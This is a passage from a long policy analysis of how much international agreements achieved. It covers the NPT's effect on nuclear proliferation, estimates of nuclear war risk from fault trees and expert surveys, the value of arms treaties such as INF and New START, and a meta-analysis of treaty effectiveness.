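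The treaty deserves direct credit for restraining the other two types of state, but not the first. Researchers cannot reliably tell the types apart, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has strong reason to hide it. CSIS therefore suggests that what effect the treaty had may be a "fundamentally unidentified question", the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke's term for a question that no feasible research design can answer.

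Matching reduces the problem, but only as far as researchers can measure what governments wanted. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how much unmeasured factors could bias their result and found that the bias would have to be quite large to reverse its direction.

A rough calculation shows how large the matching error would have to be if the treaty had no effect. If all the matched outsiders were interested in nuclear weapons, only 17% of the matched members could have been equally interested (1.14 ÷ 6.65). The other 83% would have to be countries with no interest in nuclear weapons that the matching had failed to screen out. An error that large seems unlikely, though the data would miss secret intentions.

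A smaller mistake would change the size of the result but not its direction. If half of the matched members had no interest in a bomb, the other half would have started programmes at a rate of 2.28% a year, and the treaty would have reduced the risk by 66% instead of 83%. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the treaty helped than of how much it helped.

A treaty may also be useful despite selection. *Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that joining is burdensome and that generally only governments that intend to comply will join, but that treaties can still have an effect. A government may join sincerely, and the treaty may later restrain its successor, as with the third type of member.

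A treaty could also be useful if it only showed which countries intended to seek nuclear weapons. Kaplow (2015) argues that several non-proliferation institutions together give governments information about what other states want. If a country joins the NPT, accepts stricter inspections and signs a test ban, its neighbours have less reason to suspect it and perhaps less reason to build a bomb themselves.

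Effects like this could cause comparisons between members and outsiders to underestimate the treaty's benefit. In 1977 Lewis Dunn and William Overholt described possible chain reactions in which one country's weapons would lead others to seek their own. One ran from India and Pakistan through Iran and Saudi Arabia to Iraq and beyond. If the treaty stopped a programme near the start of such a chain, countries further along would be safer whether or not they had joined, and comparing the two groups would miss this shared benefit.

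### Allies, Iraq and North Korea

Histories of individual countries can help to separate the treaty's effect from that of other barriers to the bomb. CSIS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* names two barriers besides treaties: American promises to defend allies, and penalties such as sanctions for countries caught trying to build a bomb. Export controls are another barrier, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which works alongside the NPT, regulates sales of nuclear technology.

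For America's allies, the promise of protection probably mattered more than the treaty. Yusuf reports that in 1960, ten years before the NPT took effect, US intelligence expected European allies to do without their own nuclear weapons as long as American guarantees remained credible. It believed that West Germany, Canada, Australia and Japan mostly preferred cooperation with the United States to a national programme. In the 1970s some commentators still thought Japan was certain to build a bomb unless the United States strengthened its guarantee, so they evidently did not expect the treaty to stop Japan.

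But the two barriers are not fully separate. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded through the NPT to restrain their allies. A superpower could press an ally more easily when its rival was doing the same, and the treaty gave both a common rule to enforce. This explanation fits the Cold War better than the years since, when France, China, Argentina and Brazil joined the treaty and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

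Iraq shows how little inspections could do in the treaty's first two decades. It was a member but ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors missed. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that after the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces found evidence of a programme with a complete weapon design and about 36 kg of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA considers 25 kg enough for a bomb. Arms control experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test.

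The main reason Iraq is not a tenth nuclear power is therefore probably the war that other countries fought to free Kuwait. The treaty still helped afterwards, because the IAEA oversaw the destruction of Iraq's nuclear facilities. Until then, the agency's inspectors had mainly checked that countries were not misusing declared sites. From 1991 the agency committed itself to looking for undeclared sites and material as well, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that strengthens inspections. CSIS counts 133 countries that have concluded such an agreement. Even so, the agency largely missed a Syrian facility that Israel bombed in 2007.

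Inspections helped to expose North Korea's nuclear programme but did not end it. The government left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first weapon in 2006. Defenders of the NPT often say that no country has built nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards, though this is less impressive than it sounds because a country can leave first. But North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn, and it evidently thought it would be better off without inspectors.

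Critics of the NPT point out that it has no means of enforcement of its own. But inspections and penalties work together, so it is hard to divide the credit between them. In an invented example, inspections raise the chance of detecting a secret programme from 10% to 50%, and sanctions or force stop 60% of the programmes that other governments detect. This means 30% of programmes fail with inspections, compared with 6% without them. The treaty's inspections therefore add 24 percentage points to the failure rate, but they would add nothing if no government were willing to impose penalties.

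Iran partly fits this pattern. IAEA reports from 2003 described its secret programme in detail, other countries imposed sanctions, and Iran accepted limits in a 2015 agreement, with IAEA inspectors verifying its compliance. The United States later withdrew from that agreement. The histories also leave out governments that never started a programme because they expected inspectors to catch them. Deterring those governments may be the treaty's largest effect.

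### Help with civil nuclear power

The NPT may also have made it easier to build a bomb. Members that give up nuclear weapons gain access to civil nuclear technology, and people who learn to run reactors and handle nuclear material acquire some of the skills a weapons programme needs. Fuhrmann argued in an earlier study, *Spreading Temptation* (2009), that peaceful nuclear cooperation makes countries more likely to seek weapons.

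Foreign help has clearly mattered to proliferation, and Yusuf calls it a major factor over the long term. According to the 1966 intelligence estimate, Pakistan, South Africa and Egypt could not build a bomb without it. Pakistan and South Africa eventually built one.

But the NPT did not cause all of this help. The United States launched its Atoms for Peace programme in 1953, 17 years before the treaty took effect, and exporters would presumably have gone on selling reactors without it. Some of the later suppliers, including Israel and Pakistan, never joined the treaty. Only the help that countries received because of the NPT counts against it, and even that came with inspections. The offer of technology also gives domestic groups a reason to support compliance. For example, a company that runs nuclear power plants may press its government not to risk losing foreign fuel and parts.

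Inspections are a more direct cost. Every $100 million of annual government spending on them adds up to $1 billion over a decade. That is $250 million per programme prevented if the treaty prevents four in that time, or $2.5 billion if it prevents only a tenth as many because most of its apparent effect comes from selection. The American government alone planned to spend about $75 billion a year on its nuclear forces, so inspections could be a good investment even if the treaty's effect is much smaller than Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate.

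This calculation leaves out alliances, sanctions and wars, which cost far more. Most of that spending had other purposes, so not all of it should count as a cost of the treaty. But if an estimate credits the NPT with ending programmes that a war or sanctions campaign stopped, it should also include a share of those costs.

### The treaty after its 2026 review conference

The NPT's members meet regularly to review how the treaty is working. The latest conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*.

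The immediate dispute was over Iran. The United States insisted on language that faulted Iran, according to diplomats quoted in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under safeguards. At the previous conference, in 2022, Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

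Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks about disarmament. Other members have complained for decades that the five expect restraint from everyone else while keeping their own weapons. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, calls the rejected document "very modest", since it would mainly have reaffirmed support for the treaty and for members' earlier decisions. He thinks members still voice support for the treaty but have been weak at following through.

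A failed review conference does not release any member from the treaty, and members kept their obligations after the conferences of 2015 and 2022 failed. The attacks on Iran may affect the treaty more. A government considering nuclear weapons could conclude that seeking them is dangerous, which would strengthen the treaty. It could also conclude that only a nuclear weapon, and not accepting inspections, would protect it from attack.

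Another reason not to project the 83% reduction into the future is that Fuhrmann and Lupu's data end in 2000, and for most of the period the data cover, the two strongest powers both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Durable institution under fire?* warns that enforcement will become harder as power spreads to more countries with conflicting interests. CNAS, another Washington research institute, examines three NPT members, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, as potential proliferators.

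## How much arms control lowered the chance of nuclear war

Fewer nuclear-armed states should mean fewer ways for a nuclear war to start, and limits on existing arsenals are also meant to make one less likely. A lower chance of nuclear war could be worth far more than any budget saving, but it is the hardest benefit of arms control to measure because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

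### What 80 years of peace can show

Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1.0% a year without arms control and 0.9% a year with it. (Both figures are invented.) The chance of 80 years without a war is then:

- 0.990⁸⁰ = 44.8% without arms control
- 0.991⁸⁰ = 48.5% with arms control

Eighty years of peace are almost as likely under one figure as under the other, so they favour the lower figure by only 1.08 to 1 (48.5 ÷ 44.8). Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a 52% chance of being right. It would take about 3,000 years of peace to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

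Comparing the periods before and after the first limits on long-range missiles does not help either. The superpowers agreed to those limits in 1972, and there was no nuclear war in the 27 years before that or in the 54 years since.

The record does rule out very high risks. If the chance of war had been above 3.7% every year, the world would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through 80 years without one. But many lower figures fit the record about equally well, and the true risk surely varied from year to year and must have been much higher during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

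A difference too small to detect can still matter a great deal. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one war is:

- 1 − 0.990⁵⁰ = 39.5% without arms control
- 1 − 0.991⁵⁰ = 36.4% with arms control

The gap is 3.1 percentage points, so if a war would kill 10 million people, arms control would save about 313,000 lives on average. At EPA's $10.7 million per death avoided, those lives are worth $3.4 trillion before discounting, or $67 billion a year. That is more than 20 times CBO's highest estimate of what the INF Treaty saved each year, even after adjusting for inflation. The value of a statistical life is poorly suited to nuclear war, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of scale. A war could also kill far more people, and at 100 million deaths the benefit would be ten times as large.

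The whole calculation depends on the invented reduction from 1.0% to 0.9%. Researchers have tried to estimate the real figures by modelling near misses and asking experts.

### Estimating the risk from false alarms

Engineers who study nuclear power plants use fault trees, diagrams that break a disaster down into the smaller failures that could cause it. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) builds one for a war between the United States and Russia in which one country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack.

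An American warning has to pass through several stages before it can lead to a launch. The model assumes that Russia's system works in roughly the same way.

| Stage | What happens | Known frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | Operators check a signal from one type of sensor | 43 to 255 a year in the US, 1977–1983 |
| Threat Assessment Conference | A second type of sensor appears to confirm the signal | None or two a year in the US, 1977–1983 |
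| Missile Attack Conference | Leaders decide whether to launch | None known in the US; one equivalent in Russia, in 1995 |
| Launch | Missiles leave in response to a false alarm | Never |

The model multiplies the rate of false alarms by the probability of each further failure, adds up the results for the different types of alarm, and converts the total into a yearly probability:

Rate of war = Σ (alarm rate × probability of each further failure)

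Probability of war in a year = 1 − e^(−rate of war)

For example, suppose there is one serious false alarm a year. If 5% of such alarms reach the country's leaders, and the leaders launch in 10% of those cases, the rate is 0.005 and the probability of war is about 0.5% a year. (These inputs are invented.)

The launch probability is especially hard to estimate because no leader has ever launched on a false alarm. For events that have never happened, Barrett and colleagues start by assuming that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then adjust for the number of times the event could have happened but did not. After n such cases, the average estimate is 1 ÷ (n + 2), which is never zero.

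Barrett and colleagues know of only one case in which a leader considered an immediate nuclear response to a false alarm. In 1995, Russia's warning system registered a Norwegian research rocket as a possible missile from an American submarine. With only one case, their estimate of the launch probability averages one in three, so much of the estimated risk comes from their starting assumption. They acknowledge that their method is better at producing a range than a best estimate.

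The table shows their yearly probabilities of a mistaken launch. The last column gives the probabilities if leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis.

| | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 2% | 1% |
| Median estimate | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if both countries keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.3% | 0.03% |
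| Median if both countries lower their alert level half of the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The upper end of the range is 350 times the lower end in one column and 5,000 times in the other. The model also relies on American false alarm rates that are more than 40 years old, because the military stopped publishing them in the 1980s.

The average estimates can be judged by what they imply about a single crisis. Barrett and colleagues assume that a crisis as serious as the Cuban missile crisis begins in about 2.7% of years. If such crises add 1 percentage point a year to the chance of a mistaken war, roughly one in three ends in a mistaken launch. The only such crisis on record did not, but one case is too little evidence to support or reject that figure.

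The engineer Martin Hellman estimated the chance of a nuclear war between the two countries at about 1% a year, close to the fault tree's median of 0.9%. But his estimate covers every cause of war, not just the mistakes covered by the fault tree. Barrett and colleagues also took their estimate of how often crises occur from his work, so the two results are not independent.

### What experts expect

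The largest survey of nuclear experts is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

The 110 experts had all worked on nuclear policy or a related field, most of them for at least five years. The survey also included 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. The experts and superforecasters typically spent about nine hours on two rounds of questions between March and August 2024.

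| Group | Median probability by 2045 | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The experts' median works out at about 0.24% a year and the superforecasters' at about 0.05%. Both are well below the fault tree's median of 0.9% a year, which would add up to a 17% chance by 2045 from mistakes alone. Part of the gap may come from the forecasting question's threshold of 10 million deaths, which a mistaken launch might not reach.

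Participants then estimated how much particular policies would lower the risk. The table gives each group's median relative risk reduction.

| Policy | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% |
| Reviews by each state of how its weapons could be used by mistake | 20% | 10% |
| Limits on high-risk AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% |
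| All nuclear-armed states ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 10% | 5% |
| Treaty to stop making material for bombs | 9% | 3% |
| US president can no longer order a launch alone | 10% | 3% |
| All six of these policies | 50% | 42% |
| Successor to New START | 20% | 5% |

The figures for a successor to New START are much less reliable than those for the other policies, because only 25 experts and 11 superforecasters gave usable answers about it, compared with more than 90 experts and 37 superforecasters for each of the others. Even for the six policies together, the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from a 31% to an 80% reduction.

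Nobody can yet check these answers. Williams and colleagues note that most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions that are settled within one to six months. Most of the experts worked at universities or think tanks, and few came from Russia, China or the Koreas. The list of policies also leaned towards restraint, although some experts think stronger arsenals would make war less likely. Experts with more years in the field tended to expect less from the policies.

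Earlier surveys are not much more helpful. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a median estimate of 20% for a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack occurred, an outcome that had an 80% chance if the estimate was right. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat by 2047 at 29%, about the same as the 30% given by 23 non-experts.

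Skilled forecasters can also disagree enormously about a single scenario. In March 2022, eight of them estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London in the following month, and the highest estimate was about four million times the lowest, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). A team on the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35% and considered an accident or false alarm the most likely path to escalation (*Russia-Ukraine Conflict*).

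### What a successor to New START might be worth

The survey's question about a successor to New START comes closest to putting a dollar value on a real arms treaty. Respondents estimated the change in risk both in percentage points and in relative terms. The values in the table are the answers multiplied by 10 million deaths and by $10.7 million per death, without discounting.

| Answer | Reduction by 2045 | Deaths avoided on average | Value |
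|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, median | 0.75 points | 75,000 | $800 billion |
| Experts, middle half | 0.03 to 2.75 points | 3,000 to 275,000 | $32 billion to $2.9 trillion |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.04 points | 4,000 | $43 billion |
| Superforecasters, middle half | 0.002 to 0.47 points | 200 to 47,000 | $2 billion to $500 billion |

Krass's highest estimate of what START I cost the United States, $167 million a year, would come to about $3.5 billion over 21 years. A similar treaty would be worth much more than it cost at either group's median, but perhaps not at the lowest figure in the table. Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, partly because wars that kill far more than 10 million people probably account for much of the benefit of preventing war. Counting those wars would raise every value in the table.

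The participants gave these answers about 18 months before New START expired. The median expert saw only a 20% chance of a successor within about three years, so most of them had already allowed for the treaty's end in their forecasts. Suppose the overall risk is 5%, including a 20% chance of a new treaty that would lower it to 4%. The risk without a new treaty is then 5.25%:

(5% − 0.2 × 4%) ÷ 0.8 = 5.25%

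Someone who held these views in 2024 and later gave up all hope of a successor should therefore have raised the estimate by only a quarter of a point. A larger increase would need some other cause, such as worse relations between the two countries.

### How treaties could change the risk

Reducing the number of weapons mainly affects how many people a war would kill. Cutting deaths by 10% lowers expected harm as much as cutting the probability of war by 10%. But deaths do not fall in proportion to warheads, because a smaller arsenal can still destroy the largest cities. Some survey participants expected little from a new treaty because the weapons it allowed could still cause a catastrophe. Much deeper cuts might do more. Barrett and colleagues note that a war using large parts of both arsenals could severely reduce food production for years, so making the arsenals too small to have that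 effect could prevent many deaths far from the fighting.

Treaties can also make weapons less vulnerable, which gives leaders less reason to strike first. A president who is confident that enough weapons would survive an attack can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, which lowers the probability in a fault tree that leaders launch in response to a warning. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), summarising later work by Barrett, recommends that the United States consider visible changes to its forces that would make Russia's retaliatory weapons less vulnerable.

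The evidence for this effect is mostly theoretical. CBO could calculate how many American warheads would survive an attack, but no calculation shows how a frightened leader would behave. Some scholars doubt that anyone can sort weapons into safe and dangerous types, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*. Others think the fear of nuclear retaliation already prevents war between the great powers, so the exact mix of weapons hardly matters.

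Time to decide is easier to model. Barrett and colleagues assume that the chance of an alarm remaining unexplained when leaders have to decide is:

P = e^(−w ÷ y)

Here w is the time available and y is the average time it takes to explain an alarm. In an invented example where an alarm takes three minutes to explain on average and leaders have nine minutes, about 5% of alarms remain unexplained. With 18 minutes, only 0.25% do, so doubling the available time removes 95% of the unexplained alarms. The INF Treaty probably helped by giving Soviet leaders more time, because it removed American missiles in Europe that could have reached Soviet targets much sooner than missiles launched from the United States.

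Inspections and advance notice of launches can prevent some alarms and help operators explain others. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett lists training exercises, weather and malfunctions among the events that a country could mistake for an attack. Advance notice would help only with planned events, such as exercises and rocket launches, and only if it reached the people monitoring the warning systems. It would not help with a faulty computer chip or a training tape loaded at the wrong time, both of which have caused false alarms.

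In the fault tree, having fewer alarms reduces the risk by less than one might expect, because Barrett and colleagues estimate the chance that an alarm reaches leaders from the number of past alarms that did not. Fewer such alarms would also mean less evidence that operators usually stop them in time.

Hotlines could make a launch less likely by letting leaders ask each other to explain an alarm. The survey's participants ranked a crisis communications network above every other general policy, and many cited the Cuban Missile Crisis as a reason. Sceptics replied that governments do not always use their hotlines. One participant pointed out that India did not use its hotline to tell Pakistan when it accidentally launched a missile in March 2022. A hotline may also be too slow, since a missile from a nearby submarine could leave leaders with almost no time to decide.

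### Does arms control only follow good relations?

Governments usually sign arms treaties when their relations are improving, and better relations could lower the risk of war with or without a treaty. Suppose the risk is 0.5% in a year of good relations and 1.5% in a year of bad ones. If governments have treaties only in the good years, the years with treaties will have a third of the risk of the years without them, even if the treaties do nothing. This resembles the selection effect among members of the NPT.

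Some critics conclude that governments must settle their political differences before they can disarm. They can point to the disarmament talks between the world wars, which did not prevent the second, and to the Cold War, when heavily armed superpowers avoided fighting each other. Supporters of disarmament answer that the interwar talks never went far enough.

In the 2024 survey, Williams and colleagues told participants to count only what a policy would cause, and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about the two governments. Some participants evidently understood the difference. One called an extension of New START an excellent sign of better relations but did not see how it would stop a country from using nuclear weapons in an escalating conflict. It is impossible to know how many others made the same distinction.

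Politics probably affects the risk of nuclear war more than treaties do. The median expert would triple their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe if a conflict between Russia and the United States killed 500 people, and estimates that a successor to New START would lower the risk by a fifth. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the question about conflict did not ask participants to count only causal effects, and fighting would also reveal that relations were already very bad.

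A treaty may also improve relations. Hafemeister (2005), a physicist who had worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, argues in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that the INF Treaty was necessary to end the Cold War peacefully. He thinks the superpowers would probably not have agreed to cut conventional forces in Europe without it, and that there would have been no START without those cuts. His argument is plausible, but he offers no evidence about what Gorbachev would have done if the INF talks had failed.

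A better reply is that a treaty signed in good times can remain in force when relations get worse. New START was still in force when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But Russia suspended its implementation a year later, when inspections and data exchanges would have been especially useful. In Barrett and colleagues' model, crises account for about half of the risk although they take up less than 0.2% of the time. A treaty that governments abandon as soon as a crisis approaches would lose much of its value.

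### Deterrence and cheating

Arms control could also make war more likely. If a country gives up weapons that deterred a rival, the rival may be more willing to attack. The Hudson Institute, an American research institute, describes a trade-off between preventing deliberate nuclear use and preventing accidents. Keeping missiles ready to launch may discourage a deliberate attack, but it leaves less time to discover a mistake.

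For example, suppose an agreement to lower alert levels cuts the yearly chance of a mistaken war from 0.5% to 0.3% but raises the chance of a deliberate one from 0.5% to 0.6%. The total falls from 1.0% to 0.9%, half the reduction we would get by counting only mistaken wars. If the chance of a deliberate war rose to 0.8% instead, the total would increase to 1.1%.

Barrett and colleagues' fault tree covers only mistaken wars, so it doesn't show how the measures it models would affect the risk of intentional war. They warn that a country could promise to keep its submarines far away and then use them for a surprise attack. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute says researchers should study the effect on intentional war before anyone recommends these measures.

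This objection mostly doesn't apply to the policies in the 2024 survey. No participant thought a crisis communications network would increase the risk. But 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought ending the president's sole authority to order a launch would increase it, mainly because they thought a slower response might weaken deterrence.

Cheating raises a similar worry, because a country that obeys a treaty could fall behind one that secretly breaks it. In Senate debates on arms control, Jesse Helms argued that the Soviet Union would cheat on a scale that threatened American security. When the Senate approved START I, it therefore required the president to compare the military importance of Soviet violations of the main arms treaties with that of Soviet compliance.

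Hafemeister, who was on the committee's staff when it set this requirement, thought the resulting March 1993 report was poor. It had four pages on violations of the INF Treaty, but only a fifth of a page on compliance and another fifth comparing the two. He made the comparison himself using figures the Senate had already published.

| Soviet violations of the INF Treaty | Soviet compliance |
|---|---|
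| Nearly 200 improper movements of missiles on their launchers | 1,846 missiles destroyed |
| Two missiles left at a base | 825 launchers destroyed |
| Ten days without X-ray checks at the Votkinsk factory | 3,154 warheads' worth of missile capacity removed |
| 72 undeclared missiles in Eastern Europe (a "probable" violation) | |

Hafemeister judged that none of the six confirmed violations was militarily significant, including the first three in the table. Most came from carelessness or disagreements about procedure. The 72 missiles were more serious, and an American agency concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith. But the missiles were only about 4% of the number destroyed, and the Soviet Union had given them to its allies before the treaty took effect. The treaty also removed more than three times as many Soviet warheads as American ones.

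These figures are strong evidence against the claim that cheating cancelled the treaty's benefits in its early years. A treaty can be useful without perfect compliance. Paul Nitze, a former American negotiator, told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond.

Counting missiles does not show how much the chance of war fell, and Hafemeister's count covers only the treaty's first few years. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a new missile that the treaty banned.

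## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table lists the main estimates. Each attribution rating is a judgement about how well the evidence separates the treaty's effect from other causes. Every estimate in the ranges rests on a reasonable baseline, but the two ends of a range are rarely equally likely.

| Agreement and outcome | Baseline | Headline estimate | Attribution | Range of defensible estimates | Observed or modelled |
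|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol: American skin cancers avoided | Emissions grow until 2100 | 443 million | Weak | 104 million (to 2100) to 443 million | Modelled |
| Montreal Protocol: greenhouse gases avoided in 2010 | Production grows 2% to 3% a year | 9.7 to 12.5 billion tonnes | Moderate | 5.6 to 12.5 billion tonnes | Emissions observed, baseline modelled |
| Montreal Protocol: warming avoided | CFC use grows about 3% a year | 2.5°C by 2100 | Weak | 0.5°C to 1°C by mid-century, up to 2.5°C by 2100 | Modelled |
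| Montreal Protocol: patents on CFC substitutes | Trend for similar pollutants | Almost 400% more | Fairly strong | 135% to almost 400% more | Observed |
| Multilateral Fund: cost of the phase-out | No reductions without grants | $8.59 per ODP kg | Weak | $8.59 to $14.61, if the Fund caused all of it | Spending observed, effect assumed |
| ABM Treaty: American sites not built | Official plan for 12 sites | 11 sites | Moderate | 1 to 3 sites | Early construction observed, rest assumed |
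| SALT II limits: cost of matching the Soviet Union | Soviet force grows to 21,000 warheads | $94 billion | Weak | Nothing to $94 billion | Modelled |
| INF Treaty: budget savings | Missiles stay in Europe | Up to $1.1 billion a year | Fairly strong | $0.2 billion to $1.1 billion a year | Projected from known costs |
| START I: budget savings | Plan of January 1990 | Nearly $7 billion a year | Weak | Almost nothing to $12 billion a year | Projected from military plans |
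| New START: cost of expansion after it ends | Expansion to START I limits | $439 billion | Weak | Nothing to $439 billion | Modelled |
| NPT: chance of seeking nuclear weapons | Similar countries outside the treaty | 83% lower | Moderate | No clear effect to 83% lower | Observed |
| Successor to New START: chance of nuclear catastrophe | No new treaty | 20% lower | Very weak | 5% to 20% lower (group medians) | Expert judgement |

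### Baselines change the results more than measurement does

CBO's two 1991 estimates for START I differ more than twentyfold only because they start from different military plans. Measurement errors are usually much smaller. For example, EPA's skin cancer model estimates about 11% more melanomas than appear in American statistics.

Measurement matters more when researchers compare countries. Murdoch and Sandler's link between income and early CFC cuts disappeared once Wagner used better emission figures.

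Better data on what happened after a treaty will therefore do little to narrow most of the ranges. It would help more if governments recorded, before negotiations began, what they expected to build, buy or emit. Those records might overstate governments' plans, because a government that wants a good bargain has reason to exaggerate.

The strongest evidence in the table concerns the outcomes that matter least in themselves. Dugoua could compare patents on CFC substitutes with patents on other chemicals, and Fuhrmann and Lupu could compare NPT members with non-members. But patents do not themselves prevent skin cancer, and a weapons programme that never starts lowers the chance of war by an unknown amount. Converting either result into lives saved requires a model of what would have happened without the treaty.

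Many of the figures come from organisations with a stake in them. EPA enforces the American ozone rules whose benefits it estimates, and the Multilateral Fund publishes its own cost per tonne. Opponents of treaties have interests too. Perle was defending his own administration's decision when he told Congress that dropping SALT would hardly change either side's forces.

An estimate can be right even if the analyst had a stake in the result, and analysts with no stake can also disagree widely. CBO and GAO both worked for Congress and had no obvious reason to favour or oppose the INF Treaty, but CBO's highest estimate of the yearly savings was about five times GAO's.

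### Ozone chemistry is easier to study than the chance of war

Scientists can measure chlorine in the stratosphere, ozone overhead and ultraviolet radiation on the ground, and can test in a laboratory how one affects the next. This leaves human behaviour as the main unknown in the ozone estimates, at least until the point at which the models show the ozone layer collapsing. Scientists also understand the physical effects of nuclear weapons fairly well, but they cannot measure how likely a leader is to use them.

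CFCs were also easier to control by treaty than most dangerous technologies. They were made in chemical plants that governments could find and count, and by 1987 chemists knew most of the molecules that might replace them.

Some researchers call a problem "benign" when countries want the same thing and "malign" when their interests conflict. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of this research, reports that some classify ozone as a benign problem for the European Community, which would explain why the Community met its targets quickly. River pollution is often more malign, because the upstream country pays for the clean-up and the downstream country benefits.

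This explanation may understate the treaty's effect. European governments at first wanted only a freeze on CFCs, and the treaty helped change their interests by making substitutes cheaper. A problem can look easy to solve in hindsight because an agreement made it easier.

Arms treaties face a further difficulty because each party may try to gain an advantage within the rules. Suppose, using invented figures, that a treaty stops the United States from buying $10 billion worth of missiles. If its rival then builds cruise missiles that the treaty does not cover, and the United States spends $6 billion on defences against them, the net saving is only $4 billion. If instead the treaty also stops the rival from building missiles that the United States would have spent $5 billion to match, the saving is $15 billion. An analyst who counts only the spending that a treaty forbids could therefore overstate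 or understate the saving.

The ozone treaty faced a milder version of this problem until every country had joined, because CFC production could have moved to outsiders.

The two kinds of agreement also differ in how long they last. A government that has destroyed missiles can build new ones when relations get worse, while a company that has closed its CFC plant and redesigned its products has little reason to go back, although some Chinese foam makers did. None of the American agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia in the table is still in force, so each could directly prevent spending or danger only for a limited time.

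### What happens when researchers pool many treaties

People often estimate the likely outcome of a new treaty from a reference class of past ones. The Montreal Protocol and the main nuclear agreements make a poor reference class if they were unusually successful. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on treaties in general.

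Mathieu Poirier and his co-authors searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties statistically. Only 82 of those studies, covering 53 treaties, reported their results in enough detail to combine, as Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The review included only treaties between more than two countries, so it excluded the main American agreements with the Soviet Union.

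The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and air pollution, so the researchers needed a common scale. They had first planned to divide each effect by the standard deviation of the outcome, according to Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016), in *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*. That would have given a rough measure of size. The published study used Z-statistics instead:

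Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error of the estimate

A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. A treaty that reduces pollution by 20% with a standard error of 10 percentage points has a Z of 2, and so does one that reduces it by 2% with a standard error of 1 point, although the first effect is ten times as large. Pooled Z-statistics can therefore show whether studies tend to find effects in the intended direction, but not how much a typical treaty achieves.

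Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The pooled results for environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security treaties showed no measurable effect. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, reports that two of the largest intended effects among the studies of social outcomes came from a trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which reduced child labour and eased migration to new member countries.

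### Did enforcement make the difference?

Hoffman and colleagues also compared four features of treaties: transparency, oversight, complaint procedures, and enforcement (penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion). Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties in these other fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

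That is a strong conclusion to draw from very few cases. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties, two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28 had enforcement mechanisms. Outside trade and finance, the finding therefore depends on two treaties, which may have succeeded for other reasons.

There are few other cases to study. *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, points out that few treaties provide for international enforcement and cites a list of five that do, including the Montreal Protocol.

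According to Poirier, trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. That suggests penalties matter less when members already gain from complying. Governments may also accept penalties mainly in treaties they intend to obey, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. Barrett's account of the Montreal Protocol supports the view that enforcement matters, but the trade restrictions he describes mainly made it costly to stay out of the treaty, rather than punishing members that broke its rules.

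Treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries also tended to have larger effects than those with hundreds of participants. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it. The Montreal Protocol's members, however, made its rules stricter as the membership grew.

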